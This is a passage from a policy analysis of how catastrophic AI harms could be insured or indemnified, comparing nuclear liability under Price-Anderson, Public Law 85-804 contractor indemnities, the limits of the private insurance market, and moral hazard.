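| Source of money | Power reactor | Weapons contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurers | About $0.5 billion | Nothing |
| Reactor owners collectively | About $15.8 billion | Nothing |
| Government, under its existing promise | Nothing | $16.59 billion |
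| No one, unless Congress votes for it | About $13.7 billion | About $13.4 billion |

Victims would be in nearly the same position either way. If they won in court, they would be sure of a little over half their losses and would depend on Congress for the rest. The contractor arrangement would cost taxpayers about $16.6 billion more before Congress voted on anything.

The company that caused the accident would not pay much in the reactor case either. The owners of about 95 reactors share the industry payment, and each owes at most $165.9 million per reactor, or about 0.6 per cent of the loss for a company with one. Unlike the weapons contractor, though, a reactor owner has insurers that inspect its plant and fellow owners who know that they would have to pay for its mistakes, which give it other reasons to be careful.

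An AI pool would have far fewer members. If five labs split $15.8 billion equally, each would owe about $3.2 billion, or 19 times the payment for one reactor. Each share would be a little under a fifth of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so a large lab could probably pay and would have a strong reason to watch its competitors. A smaller developer might go bankrupt. A disaster might also cut sales across the industry just as the payments came due.

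### What an agency could promise now

Neither half of Price-Anderson would cover an AI disaster unless it involved nuclear material. An agency could instead use Public Law 85-804 of 1958, which lets the President authorise agencies with defence functions to set aside many of the usual contract rules when this would help national defence. Under an executive order, these agencies can indemnify contractors against risks that the contract defines as unusually hazardous or nuclear. The second indemnity in the Pantex contract is of this kind.

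A contractor requesting indemnification must describe the risk and its existing insurance. The head of the agency, not the official who manages the contract, decides whether to grant the request. As at Pantex, the indemnity can exceed the money Congress has appropriated.

The standard clause covers losses that insurance doesn't. It excludes losses caused by wilful misconduct or bad faith by the contractor's "principal officials", meaning its directors, officers and the managers who run the whole business or a whole plant. A lab could therefore keep its cover if an engineer knowingly skipped a safety test, but might lose it if the chief executive had ordered this. Price-Anderson would protect a weapons contractor in both cases.

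Congress has limited control over these indemnities, even though the sums could be large. An agency must normally notify the armed services committees, and wait 60 days while Congress is in session, before using the 1958 law to commit more than a set amount (originally $25 million). But the federal purchasing rules appear to exempt indemnities from this notice. The law also called for annual reports to Congress, though a report made after the year has ended would come too late to stop an agency from granting an indemnity.

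An AI contract could define the theft of a model by a foreign state as an unusually hazardous risk. It would be harder to define which losses come from the contract. If a lab supplied one model to both the Pentagon and a bank, the indemnity should not cover harm from the bank's copy. The lab would want a broad definition, but then the government would be insuring the lab's commercial business for free. Training a separate model for the government would make the boundary much clearer.

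A lab could not safely assume that the government would reimburse it without a written promise. Chemical companies that made the herbicide Agent Orange for the military settled with veterans who blamed it for their illnesses, and two of the companies asked the government to repay them. The Supreme Court ruled against them in *Hercules Inc. v. United States* (1996), reasoning that agencies generally cannot make open-ended promises to pay unless a law such as Public Law 85-804 lets them.

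### The dispute of September 2026

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September 2026 that the government should not give AI labs a liability exemption, "which is what they are asking for". He said the best way to guarantee safety is for creators to be liable for what they build, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*.

He went further in a television interview, describing the labs as warning of a 10 per cent chance of destroying the world while asking the government for a shield (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). The 10 per cent was the upper end of an estimate by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, not a company forecast.

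It isn't clear that the labs had asked for what Bessent refused. Days before the hearing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged the industry to slow down and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". He presumably meant a waiver of antitrust law, since competitors who agree to slow down together could be accused of collusion. Such a waiver would let the companies talk to one another but would not stop anyone harmed by an AI model from suing.

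Bessent had a better case against OpenAI, which had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harms from AI. Other states have focused on preventing catastrophes. Trout cites New York's RAISE Act, which defines "critical harms", and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act as laws that recognise the risk of catastrophe.

Bessent's refusal leaves open whether the government would indemnify a lab it hired. He was rejecting a general shield for private companies, while Public Law 85-804 lets the head of the agency that signs a defence contract decide whether to indemnify the contractor. Bessent's reasoning would count against such an indemnity too, but a Secretary who badly needed a lab's help might come to a different view, as the Army did with DuPont.

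### How little cover insurers sell

The labs cannot currently solve this problem by buying insurance. Munich Re offers at most $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told reporters that the largest labs would happily buy billions of dollars of cover but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

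Anthropic warns investors in its IPO filing that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

Insurers are also excluding AI risks from ordinary policies. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in filings for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, but they show how wary insurers are of AI.

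In AI Central's *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company, but fear that a fault in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of business deployments.

Insurers told Trout that a few of them might sell an AI lab a few hundred million dollars of cover, at a yearly premium of about 6 to 10 per cent of the limit. Cover of $300 million would therefore cost $18 million to $30 million a year. He expects the market to fail much beyond $500 million. Even the largest companies in any industry seem unable to buy more than about $20 billion of cover in total.

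Much of this evidence comes from people who sell AI insurance. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026), some in the industry consider the warnings of Trout's company overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products. But Munich Re's limit and Anthropic's filing support those warnings, and Anthropic would face legal trouble if it misled investors about its insurance.

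### Moral hazard and the conditions on a backstop

Moral hazard is the most obvious objection to a government backstop. Tran warns that taxpayers would bear the losses while companies kept the profits, and that AI regulation might weaken as a result. She adds that AI is less clearly a public good than a vaccine, so spending public money on the companies' risks is harder to justify.

The main reply is that the government already carries the risk, because it could not credibly refuse to help after a huge disaster. Trout and colleagues therefore want it to promise help in advance and demand something in return, such as premiums or compliance with security and transparency rules. They report that the reactor scheme has earned the government a modest surplus, whereas the federal backstop for terrorism insurance is a subsidy, and some evidence suggests that it has made policyholders less careful.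 The surplus is weak evidence about safety, though, because the government would also have profited if operators had been lucky.

Conditions on an indemnity are only useful if somebody enforces them, and the Department of Energy often failed to do so at Rocky Flats. An indemnity for AI developers would therefore need an outside regulator like the one Hastings-Woodhouse proposes to enforce its conditions.

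### Harms that are hard to trace or too large to pay

The Rocky Flats landowners' case took 26 years even though they could have their soil tested for plutonium. Victims of an AI disaster might not know which model was involved. Tran gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local company is fairly easy to identify, but the law is unsettled on whether the American developer is also responsible.

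Strict liability removes the need to prove negligence, but victims still have to show what caused the harm. Trout suggests defining a critical occurrence in advance by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, the kind of threat and what it damaged. This would work reasonably well for an attack on a power grid by an AI agent that left records, but it would do little for harms that spread slowly through many systems, which Trout accepts are always hard to insure.

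Some losses would be too large for any of these schemes to cover. Trout and colleagues put the direct health-related losses from Covid-19 at more than $10 trillion in the United States alone, over 600 times the contractor limit under Price-Anderson. A government promise to pay would mean little if an engineered epidemic did similar damage, and human extinction would leave nobody to make a claim.

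Trout replies that even if the government could never pay the damages, his fee for training runs would in effect be a tax that discourages dangerous training. He compares this with a proposal by the law professor Gabriel Weil, who wants courts to award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Trout thinks juries would estimate such risks erratically and that developers might spend the money on lawyers. A tax is more predictable, but it depends just as much on estimates that nobody can check.

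### Whether insurers make firms safer

The case for a mutual depends on whether insurers reduce accidents. Trout reviews the evidence and finds that mutuals have the best record, followed by specialised insurers. Funds that charge a whole industry a flat fee, such as the American oil spill fund financed by a tax on each barrel, should do worst because a careful company pays the same rate as a careless one.

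His most useful example is nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. A separate mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which also inspects them. When one company ignored the Institute's warnings, the Institute took its concerns to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

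These plants also had a government regulator that could close them, so their record doesn't show what insurers could do alone. The record in other industries is more mixed. Insurers sometimes underprice risks to win customers, encourage box-ticking or help companies hide information. Trout and colleagues describe cyber insurance cases in which companies suppressed an investigation's findings to avoid creating evidence against themselves.

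Insurers also do badly with risks they haven't thought of. Trout finds that they price nuclear accidents fairly well but were ruinously wrong about terrorism before 2001 and about business closures in the pandemic. AI risks are new, but insurers have started to think about them.

Frontier labs may be especially hard for an insurer to supervise. *Investigating an insurance for AI startup* rejects them as customers because they are mostly large enough to do without outside insurance and understand their own risks much better than an insurer could. A mutual insurer might partly solve this by borrowing the labs' engineers, as nuclear companies have done. But a handful of competitors would then be judging one another, and they might agree to be lenient.

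An insurer still has a stronger incentive to judge risk accurately than the auditors whom the labs have promised to hire under the White House accord. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* compares these auditors with the American institute that rates cars for crash safety. Car insurers fund the institute and lose money if its ratings are wrong, whereas an auditor who is too generous to a lab may keep the contract.

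A secret government programme would make this harder, as Groves found at Hanford. Trout and colleagues suggest that the government share summary scores from its classified tests of AI models with insurers. An insurer might accept those scores for a commercial model, but it could not inspect a secret project from summary scores alone, so the project would probably have no insurer to supervise it.

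Penalties would therefore have to provide more of the deterrent, since the government can still impose them on a contractor that it has indemnified. Civil penalties for nuclear safety averaged about $600,000 a year in the late 1990s, roughly what Anthropic now earns in five minutes. An AI contract would need far larger penalties and a rule against the government reimbursing them. It could also let the government recover indemnity payments from a lab whose senior managers had acted wilfully, an idea that Congress dropped for weapons contractors.
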